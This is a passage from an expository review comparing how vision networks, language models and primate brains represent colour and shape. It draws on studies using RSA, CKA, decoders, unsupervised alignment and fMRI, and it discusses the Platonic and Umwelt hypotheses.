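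They showed 330 standard colour chips to eleven vision transformers, rendering each chip as a flat patch and as a shaded sphere. They used RSA to compare each network with the chips' memberships. A network could score well here merely by matching CIELAB, since the memberships are related to it. To remove that part, they calculated a partial correlation:

remaining agreement = (r_NP − r_NC × r_PC) / √[(1 − r_NC²)(1 − r_PC²)]

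Here r_NP is the correlation between the network and people's graded categories, r_NC the correlation between the network and CIELAB, and r_PC the correlation between the graded categories and CIELAB. If these are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6, the remaining agreement is 0.43. The table gives the results for spheres.

| Training | Number of networks | Agreement with graded categories | Remaining after CIELAB |
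|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in hidden parts of pictures (MAE) | 2 | 0.67 | 0.46 to 0.47 |
| Pictures alone (DINOv2) | 2 | 0.55 to 0.58 | 0.23 to 0.25 |
| ImageNet labels | 2 | 0.46 to 0.56 | 0.16 to 0.24 |
| Captions (CLIP, SigLIP and similar) | 5 | 0.44 to 0.56 | −0.03 to 0.28 |

When the researchers grouped the chips into clusters instead, the eleven networks were hardly distinguishable. So two networks can have much the same categories even if one has a less human-like gradation within and between them.

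Igali and Shamoi suggest that MAE preserves colour because it has to rebuild pixels. Its lead may show that it is close to the pixel values rather than to anything specifically human. COLIBRI calculates its memberships from hue, saturation and intensity, which come directly from red, green and blue pixel values, and the partial correlation removes only the effect of CIELAB. The networks also differ in training data and size, as Igali and Shamoi point out.

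The networks' ranking changed on photographs. For the caption-trained networks, probes read the colour of the main object 12 to 14 points more accurately than the colour of the background. For MAE, the difference was 2 points or less. Caption training thus seems to tie colour to objects, while MAE represents colour across the whole scene. A picture of one plain sphere favours networks like MAE.

### Colour from text alone

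According to Igali and Shamoi, Abdou and colleagues showed in 2021 that language models trained only on text recover part of CIELAB's arrangement of colours. The result was surprising at the time, but it did not establish how large that part was or whether it was the same in every language.

Loyola and colleagues studied both questions using five text-only models of 2 to 9 billion weights, all released by 2024, and one vision-language model. The inputs were names people had given to colours, including plain descriptions in ten languages, such as "dark green", and more fanciful names in six, such as "garden's darkest night". At every layer, they averaged the vectors of the words in each name, then used a form of CKA to compare the distances between these averages with the CIELAB distances between the colours.

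The agreement was weak. In a comparison that used 122 English descriptions at a time, the text-only models had peak scores of 0.20 to 0.26, falling to between 0.08 and 0.17 in the last layer. The peak in this comparison came at layer 0 or 1 for four of the five models, although Loyola and colleagues describe it as a window in the early to intermediate layers. Layer 0 holds the vectors for separate pieces of words, before the model has combined them, which suggests that much of the colour geometry is already in the vocabulary's vectors. Names that contained a basic colour term had peak scores of about 0.31 to 0.41, while other names, such as "dull teal", stayed at or below 0.10.

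The models' activations for colour names matched more closely between languages than they matched CIELAB. For the same colours named in two languages, CKA averaged 0.56 to 0.71 at layer 0 and 0.29 to 0.56 at the last layer. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models share a geometry of colour language, not of colour perception. That is a reasonable reading of the low CIELAB scores, but the gap between those scores and the cross-language ones may be exaggerated. CIELAB has three dimensions, whereas a comparison between languages involves two sets of vectors with thousands of dimensions each. Gröger and colleagues showed that CKA can be high for such vectors even when they are unrelated. Languages also share pieces of words, which would raise the scores at early layers even without a shared representation of colour.

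Probes found more colour information than the distances suggest. One could tell warm colours from cool ones with 96.7 per cent accuracy in layer 6 of the model Mistral. Loyola and colleagues argue that probes do better on such tasks in layers whose colour representations are closer to CIELAB, and in one case the correlation between closeness and accuracy was 0.70. But the link is inconsistent, as only 12.5 per cent of the 120 correlations were statistically significant, compared with the 5 per cent expected by chance.

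### Matching colours without their names

Every comparison so far has been given which colour in one system corresponds to which in the other. RSA, for example, matches red with red before it correlates the distances. Unsupervised alignment leaves out the colour names and tests whether the distances alone are enough to work out the matches.

Suppose that two systems place four colours along a line:

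| Colour | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Crimson | 0 | 0 |
| Scarlet | 1 | 2 |
| Navy | 10 | 11 |
| Sky blue | 12 | 12 |

A and B both have the reds at one end and the blues at the other, and their distances have a correlation of 0.98. But the closest pair in A is the two reds, 1 unit apart, while the closest pair in B is the two blues, so someone who had only the distances would match A's reds with B's blues. Matching crimson to sky blue, scarlet to navy, navy to scarlet and sky blue to crimson makes every distance in A equal its counterpart in B, even though all four matches are wrong.

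The method looks for the matching that makes this cost as small as possible:

cost = sum over all pairs of colours of (distance in A − distance between their partners in B)²

The method starts with partial matches, in which red might correspond to scarlet with a probability of 0.6 and to crimson with 0.4, and tries many starting points to avoid settling on a poor solution. The researchers look at the names only afterwards, to count how many colours it matched with their counterparts.

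Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, applied this to 93 colours. 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red–green colour blindness rated pairs of colours by how different the two looked, and the researchers averaged the ratings within each group. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for the same ratings, giving each colour as the code web designers use. The table compares the results with the average ratings from people with typical vision.

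| Compared with typical vision | Correlation of distances | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| CIELAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| Red, green and blue values | 0.60 | 5.4% |

Matching colours at random would be right 1.1 per cent of the time. CIELAB correlates with people's ratings almost as well as GPT-4 does, but it is almost no help in finding the right colours without their names. GPT-4 can't just have calculated distances in either colour space, since neither space matched people's ratings as well as GPT-4 did. A version given patches of colour instead of codes did slightly worse, but the result was similar.

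These results come from GPT-4's answers to questions rather than its activations. GPT-4 may have inferred how people would rate the colours from its training text, without having a human-like colour space in any of its layers. The results also don't contradict those of Loyola and colleagues, who compared the activations of much smaller models with CIELAB. People's own ratings don't align with CIELAB, so a low score against it is weaker evidence that a model's colour space differs from people's than it first seems.

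The method is strict, but it can mislead in two ways. GPT-3.5 matched few colours exactly, but it tended to match each colour with a similar one, which the percentage doesn't reflect. An evenly spaced circle of hues would cause the opposite problem, because it fits equally well after any rotation. Alignment succeeds only if the arrangement is irregular enough to fix each colour's place.

In an earlier study, the same researchers found that the average ratings of different groups with typical vision aligned correctly, but those of typical and colour-blind groups did not. The distances between colours in the typical and colour-blind groups' ratings had a correlation of 0.57, but only 7.5 per cent of the colours matched, according to the 2023 version of the paper on GPT-4. One of the team explains in a University of Tokyo press release that we can't tell from averages whether two individuals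 with typical vision arrange colours alike.

In 2025, Wickramanayaka and Oizumi extended the approach to sixteen vision networks, using both RSA and unsupervised alignment to compare them with people's ratings. According to Igali and Shamoi's summary, CLIP reproduced the fine detail most closely. Akbarinia also found CLIP closest to people, but in Igali and Shamoi's own ranking MAE came first and CLIP was unremarkable. The three studies compared the networks with different things: rated similarity, hard categories and graded membership. Anyone claiming that a network sees colour as people do therefore needs to specify which of these it matches.

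### Shape or texture?

Shape has no equivalent of CIELAB, and researchers have mostly asked the cruder question of whether networks recognise objects by shape at all or by some other cue that usually comes with it.

A cue-conflict image separates shape from texture by combining the outline of one object with the surface pattern of another, such as a cat's outline and an elephant's skin. A network that classifies this image as a cat has relied on shape, and one that classifies it as an elephant has relied on texture. Using such images, Geirhos and colleagues found in 2019 that classifiers trained on ImageNet relied mostly on texture, while people relied mostly on shape. Changing the textures of the training images so that they no longer indicated the correct label made networks rely more on shape.

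*Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition* (Singh, Bay and Mirabile, 2020) lists some studies that found that networks rely on shape and others that found that they rely on texture. The studies disagree partly because "shape" can mean either an object's whole outline or the short pieces of contour that make it up. A network might respond to the curve of an ear and the point of a claw without representing how they fit together. According to the paper, Baker and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks can represent local shapes but fail to use them in a global context. Other work it lists found that a simple classifier, using only a summary of the textures in a network's layers, could name objects about as well as the network itself.

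A network that prefers texture can still contain information about shape. Hermann and Lampinen's *What shapes feature representations?* describes a 2019 study in which probes decoded shape more accurately than texture from the convolutional layers of a network trained on ImageNet. The probes may have decoded information that the network didn't use for its answers.

Most of this work left out colour, which Singh and colleagues tested separately. They trained networks on six collections of ordinary photographs, then tested them on new photographs, each shown in normal colours, in grey, and with the colour channels swapped, which turns a red strawberry blue. Texture and outline stay the same in all three versions. Accuracy was highest with normal colours, lower in grey and lowest with swapped colours. People's accuracy follows the same order, but the differences are much smaller.

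How much removing colour lowered accuracy depended more on the dataset than on the network's design. It lowered accuracy much more on 200 species of birds than on breeds of cats and dogs. Networks pretrained on ImageNet relied less on colour, and randomly changing colours during training reduced this reliance further but did not improve accuracy on normal photographs. Because training data and methods strongly affected how networks used texture and colour, the biases of classifiers from 2019 and 2020 are a poor guide to current vision and vision-language models, which are trained on different images and for different tasks.

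### When a task needs only one property

Hermann and Lampinen studied what happens to a property such as colour when a network has to name only another, such as shape. They made pictures that combined ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures, and trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to name one of the three properties while the others varied independently. They tested each network on values of the other properties that it had not seen in training, so a network trained to name colours had to name them on unfamiliar shapes.

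Probes could identify colour, shape and texture from the upper layers of untrained networks better than chance. Colour was the easiest and texture the hardest. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet with random weights, a probe identified colour without error.

Training strengthened the property that the task needed and weakened the other two. Probes decoded those two less accurately than in the untrained network, though still better than chance. A network trained to name shapes therefore partly suppresses colour, and more strongly in the later layers of AlexNet.

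The researchers then trained networks on images in which two properties predicted the class equally well. For example, every triangle might be red and every square blue. The trained networks represented colour much more clearly than shape, and shape much more clearly than texture. The order was the same in untrained networks. Shape was harder to read from some layers of AlexNet after training than before, although it predicted the class perfectly.

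That order seems to contradict the texture bias of ImageNet classifiers. The most likely explanation is that the images differ. Hermann and Lampinen used plain figures with sharp outlines and artificial patterns, whereas photographs of animals have rich, distinctive textures and outlines that change with pose. Which property is easiest depends on how the images present it.

How easy a property was to learn also affected how similar separate networks became. Using RSA, Hermann and Lampinen found an average similarity of 0.62 between networks trained to name shapes and 0.41 between networks trained to name textures. Two untrained networks also scored 0.62, so learning to name shapes had not made networks more alike. Networks trained on different properties were less similar to each other than either was to an untrained network.

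### Is colour the more consistent concept?

On simple pictures, networks do organise colours and shapes as people do. Colour can be read from even untrained networks, and networks of several designs draw similar borders between colour categories. Savietto and colleagues steered vision-language models and found that the directions for colour also carry over better from plain figures to photographs than those for shape.

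Part of this advantage requires no learning. Every network receives each pixel's colour as the same three numbers, while a shape exists only in the relations among many pixels. Networks that do little more than preserve their input will therefore represent colour similarly, as the 68 per cent for raw pixel values suggests. Shape has to be learned, and different networks can learn it in different ways.

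The answer is much less certain for real objects. Taylor and Xu found that the similarities among colours depended on the object in the later layers of trained networks, so the consistency seen with plain figures may not hold in a network that has to name hats and necklaces. Shape may contribute a good deal to the kinds of object that Mahner and colleagues found recurring across vision models, but we can't tell how much from their photographs.

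There is also no neutral way to choose the colours and shapes for a test. Ten colours spread around the hue circle are easier to tell apart than ten irregular polygons, but shape would probably have the advantage if the test used ten shades of red with a circle, a cross and a star. An experimenter could make the comparison fairer by choosing colours and shapes that people confuse equally often. CIELAB is a rough guide for choosing the colours, but shape has no agreed set of dimensions. Candidates include elongation, curvature, symmetry and the number of corners.

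Even then, the tests of colour and shape would not be equally difficult. A cup's outline changes with the viewing angle, and a network must ignore those changes to recognise its shape. Lighting causes a similar problem for colour, since a white cup at sunset reflects orange light into the camera. Most of the colour experiments described here used colour codes or flat, evenly coloured patches, so they tested colour without this problem, under easier conditions than those for recognising shape in photographs.

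## Do brains code colour and shape in a consistent and reusable way?

As with networks, we can ask whether different brains represent red similarly, and whether one brain represents red the same way across different red objects. Neuroscientists use many of the same tests, including RSA and probes, which they usually call decoders. But researchers can read every unit of a network, whereas in a brain they can record only a small sample of cells or a blurred average of many.

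Signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, in an area at the back of the head called V1. They then pass through V2, V3 and V4. These areas are retinotopic, which means that neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring parts of the scene. The inferior temporal cortex lies further forward and responds to objects. The temporal pole is the front tip of the temporal lobe. The prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, is important for rules and decisions.

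Many of these areas carry information about colour, but they don't all arrange it in the same way. *Temporal Evolution of Color Representations Measured with Magnetoencephalography* (Goddard and Mullen, 2025) describes earlier brain scans in which researchers could decode colour from V1, V2, V4 and an area next to V4. Activity patterns in V4 and the neighbouring area matched the colours' perceived similarity more closely than those in V1 and V2.

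### What can a brain recording resolve?

Most studies of people use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. It gives one reading for each voxel, a block of tissue usually a few millimetres wide that contains very many cells. Electrodes can record single cells, but only in a few places at a time. According to *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates*, fewer than half of the macaque's known visual areas are well studied. Scalp sensors can follow activity from one millisecond to the next, but Hajonides, Nobre and colleagues (2021) note in *Decoding visual colour from scalp electroencephalography measurements* that its source in the brain is ambiguous.

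Averaging over many cells can change what kind of code a brain seems to have. Suppose that four cells have a conjunctive code, and that the two cells for red objects lie in one voxel and the two for green objects in another:

| Picture | Four cells | Two voxels |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Red square | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Green circle | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Green square | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1) |

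A decoder trained to read colour from the voxels' responses to circles works perfectly on squares, even though no single cell responds to red across both shapes. If each voxel instead contained one cell of every kind, all four pictures would produce the same reading and no decoder could recover the colour. So fMRI can make a conjunctive code look factored, or miss a code entirely.

In practice, brain scans can miss colour signals. In pilot studies for *Interactive shape and color representation in visual working memory for colored objects*, the researchers could reliably decode the colours of real-world objects only from areas that specialise in colour. In an area where colour can't be decoded, a shape decoder might work equally well when the colour changes. This could mean that shape and colour are independent there, or that the scanner missed the colour signal. But if changing the colour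 makes the shape decoder worse, colour must affect the area's activity, even if the effect is too weak for colour itself to be decoded.

### Reading one brain with a decoder trained on others

A decoder trained on one person's voxels won't normally work on another person's. *Human retinotopic mapping* (Ribeiro, Benson and Puckett, 2025) describes the layout of visual areas as largely consistent across people, but with substantial individual differences. Researchers therefore have to align the two people's brain data first, just as they have to map one network's activations onto another's before reusing a probe.

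Bannert and Bartels (2025), in *Large-Scale Color Biases in the Retinotopic Functional Architecture Are Region Specific*, did this without using colour. As Dolan (2025), in *Neuroscientists can now predict what color you’re seeing*, explains, they scanned 15 people watching a black-and-white checkerboard pattern move across the visual field. They then fitted a model of the form

activity of a person's voxels ≈ W × shared response

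The shared response is the same for everyone because everyone watched the same patterns, but each person has their own table of weights, W. The researchers could use these weights to convert any later scan into a common space.

The participants also watched expanding rings in red, green or yellow, each at two levels of brightness. Bannert and Bartels trained a decoder on some participants' converted scans and tested it on a person whose colour scans were not used in training. It identified both colour and brightness significantly better than chance. According to ZME Science, this worked in areas V1, V2, V3, hV4 (the human V4) and LO1, a nearby area on the side of the brain.

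It may seem odd that checkerboards can help to decode colour. An example with two voxels in each of two people shows how:

| Voxel | Checkerboard at the centre | Checkerboard at the edge | Yellow rings | Red rings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A, voxel 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Person A, voxel 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Person B, voxel 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Person B, voxel 2 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

The checkerboards match A's voxel 1 with B's voxel 2 because both respond to the centre of the scene. In A, yellow activates the central voxel more than the outer one, and red does the reverse. The same rule works in B only because the colours produce the same pattern there. If the pattern were reversed, the decoder would get every answer wrong.

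Decoding across people therefore depends on a shared relation between colour and place in their brains. Bannert and Bartels found such a relation. For example, some parts of the cortex that process the centre of gaze responded more to yellow, while parts that process the periphery responded more to red or green, and the pattern differed between areas. They could also predict from other people's scans which colour a voxel would respond to most. They suspect that some functional or evolutionary pressure produced this common layout, according to the University of Tübingen's *Signals from the brain reveal what color a person is seeing*.

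Aligning brains in this way assumes that the same mapping relates two people's responses to checkerboards and their responses to colours. The successful decoding shows that this is at least partly true. A failure would have been harder to interpret, because the method could miss a fine colour code that two people share. For example, two cells may respond to the same spot in the scene, one preferring red and the other green, and no black-and-white pattern could reveal which was which.

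The decoder may also have used a still coarser signal, the overall strength of the response. *The neural origin for asymmetric coding of surface color* found, with both electrodes and fMRI, that V1 responds more strongly to red than to green and more strongly to blue than to yellow. If everyone's V1 responds most to red, a decoder could identify red from response strength alone. The predictions for single voxels make it less likely that the decoder used only this signal. Technology Networks' *Do we all see red the same way* notes other limits, including that all 15 participants had normal colour vision and that the experiment tested only three colours.

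These findings don't settle whether red looks the same to two people, as Bannert stresses in Neuroscience News' *Your Red Is My Red*. The experiment compared patterns of brain activity, and people with the same pattern might have different experiences. Even if brain activity determines experience, the result doesn't show that the participants' experiences were alike, because they shared only a coarse pattern over millimetres of tissue, which many different states of the underlying cells could produce.

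### Cells that respond to both colour and shape

Many cells in the brain respond to both colour and shape. In *The representation of colored objects in macaque color patches*, Chang, Bao and Tsao (2017) recorded from three colour patches, small regions of the inferior temporal cortex with many colour-selective cells, while showing monkeys pictures of objects in systematically varied hues. All three patches carried information about both hue and shape, but hue information that held across shapes was much stronger in the two anterior patches than in the middle one. A disproportionate share of the activity in one anterior patch also represented the hues and shapes of primate faces and bodies.

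Cells that specialise in shape can have colour preferences too. In *Color Tuning of Face-Selective Neurons in Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex*, Duyck, Chang and colleagues (2021) found that face-selective cells responded weakly to pictures of faces that varied only in colour. But when the pictures kept their natural pattern of light and dark, many of the cells responded more to warm colours. Other nearby cells had the same preference, so it wasn't specific to face-selective cells.

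A cell that responds to both colour and shape isn't necessarily part of a conjunctive code. Both units in the two-unit network at the start respond to both properties, yet the code is perfectly factored because the effects of colour and shape add. Taylor and Xu (2022), in *Representation of color, form, and their conjunction*, tested for this additivity with fMRI in people, using orientation and curvature as simple forms. They could decode colour and form from V1 to V4 and from several areas that specialise in one or the other, and found independent, additive coding of both. Additive voxels don't guarantee additive cells, as the example with four cells showed, so this evidence is best used alongside recordings such as those of Chang and colleagues.

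In the macaque, the colour patches further forward carried more information about hue that held across shapes, whereas Taylor and Xu found that in later layers of networks, the similarities among colours depended more on the object. But Chang and colleagues chose patches that specialise in colour, while the network measurements used whole layers. A fairer comparison would select the most colour-selective units in each layer and test whether their colour code also becomes less dependent on shape in later layers.

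### From a shape to the colour that goes with it

A black-and-white drawing of a crescent can bring to mind the yellow of a banana. In *The representation of object concepts across the brain*, Loggia, Feibes and colleagues (2025) looked for places in the brain where such a shape and its colour produce related activity. Two macaques spent years learning a set of simple objects on touchscreens in their home cages. Each object had a fixed shape and colour and earned the same amount of juice. By the end, when shown only the shape or only the colour, the monkeys picked the matching colour or shape from several options 97.7 and 87.3 per cent of the time.

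In the scanner, a monkey saw either a colourless shape or a shapeless blob of colour for nine seconds, then chose the image's partner from four options by moving its eyes. Loggia and colleagues analysed only the activity from before the options appeared, so the monkey's choice could not affect the results. They collected 13,952 trials in nearly 100 hours of scanning.

Decoders trained and tested on the same kind of cue worked best in V1 and V2. They became less accurate further forward through the visual areas, then improved again in the frontal cortex. Decoders trained on shapes and tested on the associated colours, or the reverse, hardly worked in the retinotopic areas but did work in the anterior inferior temporal cortex, the temporal pole and two parts of the frontal cortex. Eye movements are an unlikely explanation, because they predicted the object only 4 percentage points better than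 chance in one monkey and 2 points better in the other.

This is weaker evidence of a reusable code than a colour decoder that works on new shapes would be, because a conjunctive code could produce the same result. Every colour came with only one shape, so a cell dedicated to one object could respond to either cue. The brain would then have a stable representation of each object, but no representation of red that it could reuse for other objects.

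The distances between patterns are some evidence against a code of unrelated cells. Such a code should make the patterns for three colourless shapes associated with red, orange and blue equally different from one another. In the anterior inferior temporal cortex and temporal pole, however, the distances followed the colour circle, so shapes associated with similar colours tended to have similar patterns. The frontal cortex had no such order. This comparison used only six hues and two monkeys. It also depended on a space the decoder had learned, since ordinary RSA on small patches of cortex didn't recover the arrangement.

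The monkeys' mistakes give some evidence of how they used these representations. When a monkey was about to choose wrongly, activity in visual cortex still reflected which cue it had seen, while activity in the upper part of the prefrontal cortex best predicted the mistaken choice. Loggia and colleagues conclude that the anterior temporal areas hold the concept and that the upper prefrontal cortex reads it out to make a decision. They only recorded activity, so they couldn't test this by changing the representation and checking whether the choice changed.

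Two further experiments suggest that earlier areas also take part. V2, V3 and V4 responded more to colourless shapes that had a learned colour than to equally familiar shapes that had none. V2 to V4 and much of the inferior temporal cortex also responded more to objects in the wrong colour than in the right one. Both sets contained the same colours and shapes, so those areas must have been sensitive to how they were combined. Loggia and colleagues attribute both effects to feedback from the areas that store the concepts. They acknowledge that the earlier areas might hold the associations too, in a form that fMRI can't detect.

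### Does red stay the same when the task changes?

A brain may also need the same colour for different purposes. Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025), in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, trained two macaques to judge pictures that varied gradually from red to green and from one shape, called a bunny, to another, called a tee. The monkeys answered by looking at one of four corners of the screen:

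| Task | Property to judge | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Shape | Bunny: upper left; tee: lower right |
| C1 | Colour | Green: upper left; red: lower right |
| C2 | Colour | Green: lower left; red: upper right |

C1 combines the colour judgement from C2 with the eye movements from S1. The researchers recorded cells in five brain areas and trained decoders to tell red from green during one colour task, then tested them on the other. Because the two tasks required different eye movements, a decoder could not succeed by decoding the movement instead of the colour.

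In the lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobe, the decoders worked in both directions. A decoder for eye movements trained on S1 also worked on C1. C1 therefore seems to reuse one task's colour subspace and another's movement subspace. On individual trials, activity in the colour subspace predicted later activity in the movement subspace that C1 required, but not in the subspace for the other pair of corners.

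Colour decoders carried over less well in the other cortical areas, and not at all in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. The researchers recorded 480 cells in the lateral prefrontal cortex but only 64 to 239 in each of the other areas, which could explain some of the difference. But the movement decoders carried over in every area, so the smaller samples can't explain all of it.

The monkeys used each subspace more or less strongly depending on which task they thought they were doing. They weren't told when the task changed and had to work it out from their rewards. Tafazoli and colleagues estimated the monkeys' belief about the task from neural activity before each picture appeared. In blocks where C1 replaced S1 as the task using the upper-left and lower-right corners, the shared colour decoder's accuracy rose from 64 to 69 per cent as the monkeys learned, while the shape decoder's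 fell from 53 to 49 per cent, about chance. These changes are small, and the rise for colour was only just statistically significant. But colour was also easier to decode when activity before the picture indicated more strongly that the task was C1.

Other studies find reusable parts in the frontal lobe. The review *Cognitive Control* describes experiments in which decoders trained on people's prefrontal activity during familiar tasks also worked on new combinations of the same rules. Schenkman (2026), in *Cortical area remixes macaques’ knowledge blocks to solve new problems*, reports that monkeys trained to draw simple symbols, such as circles and zigzags, later drew complex figures made from them at the first attempt. In the ventral premotor cortex, which helps to plan movements, the activity patterns for the simple symbols recurred when the monkeys prepared to draw a new figure. These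 patterns are the kind of recurring part Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for, but they belong to planning how to draw a shape rather than to seeing one.

Reuse isn't universal, even within the frontal lobe. Awan, Mushiake and Matsuzaka (2023) recorded from another part of the prefrontal cortex during two versions of a reaching task and found a separate set of cells for each (*Non-overlapping sets of neurons encode behavioral response determinants across different tasks*). Tafazoli and colleagues point out that separate codes can be useful because they make learning one task less likely to disrupt another. Shared codes, however, make it easier to apply what was learned in one task to the next.

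A shared code can also preserve other information. An abstract in *28th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2019), on work that Bernardi and colleagues published in full in 2020, explains that a brain could represent a concept in general by ignoring all the details of particular examples, but could then represent only that concept. The researchers constructed codes that carry several concepts at once, with a decoder for each that works on new examples. They found such codes in the prefrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex and hippocampus of monkeys doing a task whose rules kept reversing. They also found similar codes in an artificial network, which suggests that the codes don't require anything unique to brains.

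### Does the code last?

The weights of an artificial network usually stay fixed while researchers study it, but a brain keeps learning. For *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) recorded neural activity in two macaques, starting on their first day on a new task. The monkeys saw a colour and then a shape. Blue followed by a square, for example, led to a reward, as did green followed by a diamond, but the other two pairings did not, so neither colour nor shape alone predicted the reward.

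At the start of training, the prefrontal cells responded to apparently random mixtures of colour, shape and their combination, and a decoder could read all three. Over several weeks, colour and shape became harder to decode, while the combination that predicted the reward stayed as easy to decode as before. This is another reason not to treat a code as a fixed property of a brain area.

The researchers then added pink and khaki, which signalled the same two rules as blue and green. Early on, the way cells distinguished blue from green didn't predict how they would respond to pink and khaki. By the end, a decoder trained on one pair of colours worked on the other, because the activity had come to represent which rule applied. Two colours that look quite different could therefore produce similar activity if they signalled the same rule. Prefrontal cortex can thus form a reusable concept by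 representing what colours signal rather than their hue.

Codes may also change when there is nothing new to learn. In what neuroscientists call representational drift, the responses of individual cells to the same stimulus change gradually over days or weeks, although behaviour stays the same. Researchers have reported drift in several areas of the mouse brain. Drift would cause errors in a fixed decoder, but it would not necessarily change the pattern of distances. Suppose a brain's code changed from that of the first factored network described at the start to that of the second. The distances between pictures would stay in the same proportions, but a decoder that called any picture with a sum above 6 red would now call the green square red, because its vector would have become (4, 4).

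Drift seems to be limited in at least some visual areas. *An implanted lennula approach to measure neural Ca2+ responses* followed more than a hundred cells in two marmosets, which are small monkeys. The cells that the researchers could keep tracking in V3 and the motion-sensitive area MT responded reliably to pictures and films for up to three weeks. That is short compared with the years for which a person can recognise red, and the experiment did not test colour separately.

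The brain's response to a colour changes over time, even during a single glimpse. Goddard and Mullen showed eight people 14 hues at three levels of brightness and measured the magnetic fields from their brain activity. Responses to similar hues first formed broad clusters, and differences within each cluster emerged later. This sequence was the same whether people attended to the exact colour or to its category. A network may produce only one activation vector for each layer, so the result of comparing it with a brain can depend on which moment of the brain's response the researcher chooses.

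### One reality or many?

If brains and networks share representations, the reason, according to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, is that both learn the structure of the same world. Mahner and colleagues found a link between widely shared dimensions and macaque cortex, which fits this view.

Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*. "Umwelt" is a biologist's term for the world as a particular organism perceives it, which depends on its senses, body and needs. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet light but not red. According to the hypothesis, two systems have similar representations to the extent that they developed under similar constraints, which for a network include its design, training data and task. Most of the networks in these studies learned from photographs that people took, often with labels that people chose,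 so any resemblance to human brains would be unsurprising.

The two hypotheses differ on why systems represent things differently. If all capable systems approach a single best representation, most differences between them should come from error or incomplete learning. Bosch and colleagues reply that many differences are systematic and useful. For example, mantis shrimps have sixteen types of light receptor where people have three, and networks trained to recognise dog breeds detect different features from those trained to detect tumours. Individuals of one species can also differ systematically. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* found that the arrangement of activity in monkeys' prefrontal cortex revealed different strategies for the same task.

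Differences between species are weaker evidence against the Platonic hypothesis than they seem. Huh and colleagues already expect two systems' representations to agree only as far as their inputs share information, and bees can't see red. The Umwelt hypothesis is also hard to refute, because it allows for some representations that all systems share and attributes them to overlapping constraints. The hypotheses differ more clearly over what happens as systems improve. Bosch and colleagues predict that a bee with a much larger brain and far more experience would still not have human representations.

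A better test would keep the input the same and change only the purpose. Akbarinia's 24 networks came close to this, since they differed only in their training task, and their agreement with people's colour categories varied widely. This favours the Umwelt hypothesis for networks with a single task. A defender of the Platonic hypothesis can answer that the differences would shrink if each network had to do many tasks. Bosch and colleagues propose training networks with more varied data, designs and goals to find out which resemble people and which resemble other species. For colour, macaques are a poor comparison because their visual system is so similar to ours. Comparing networks with bees would test the two explanations more strictly, especially if some of the networks learned from pictures that included ultraviolet light and had to find flowers instead of naming objects.
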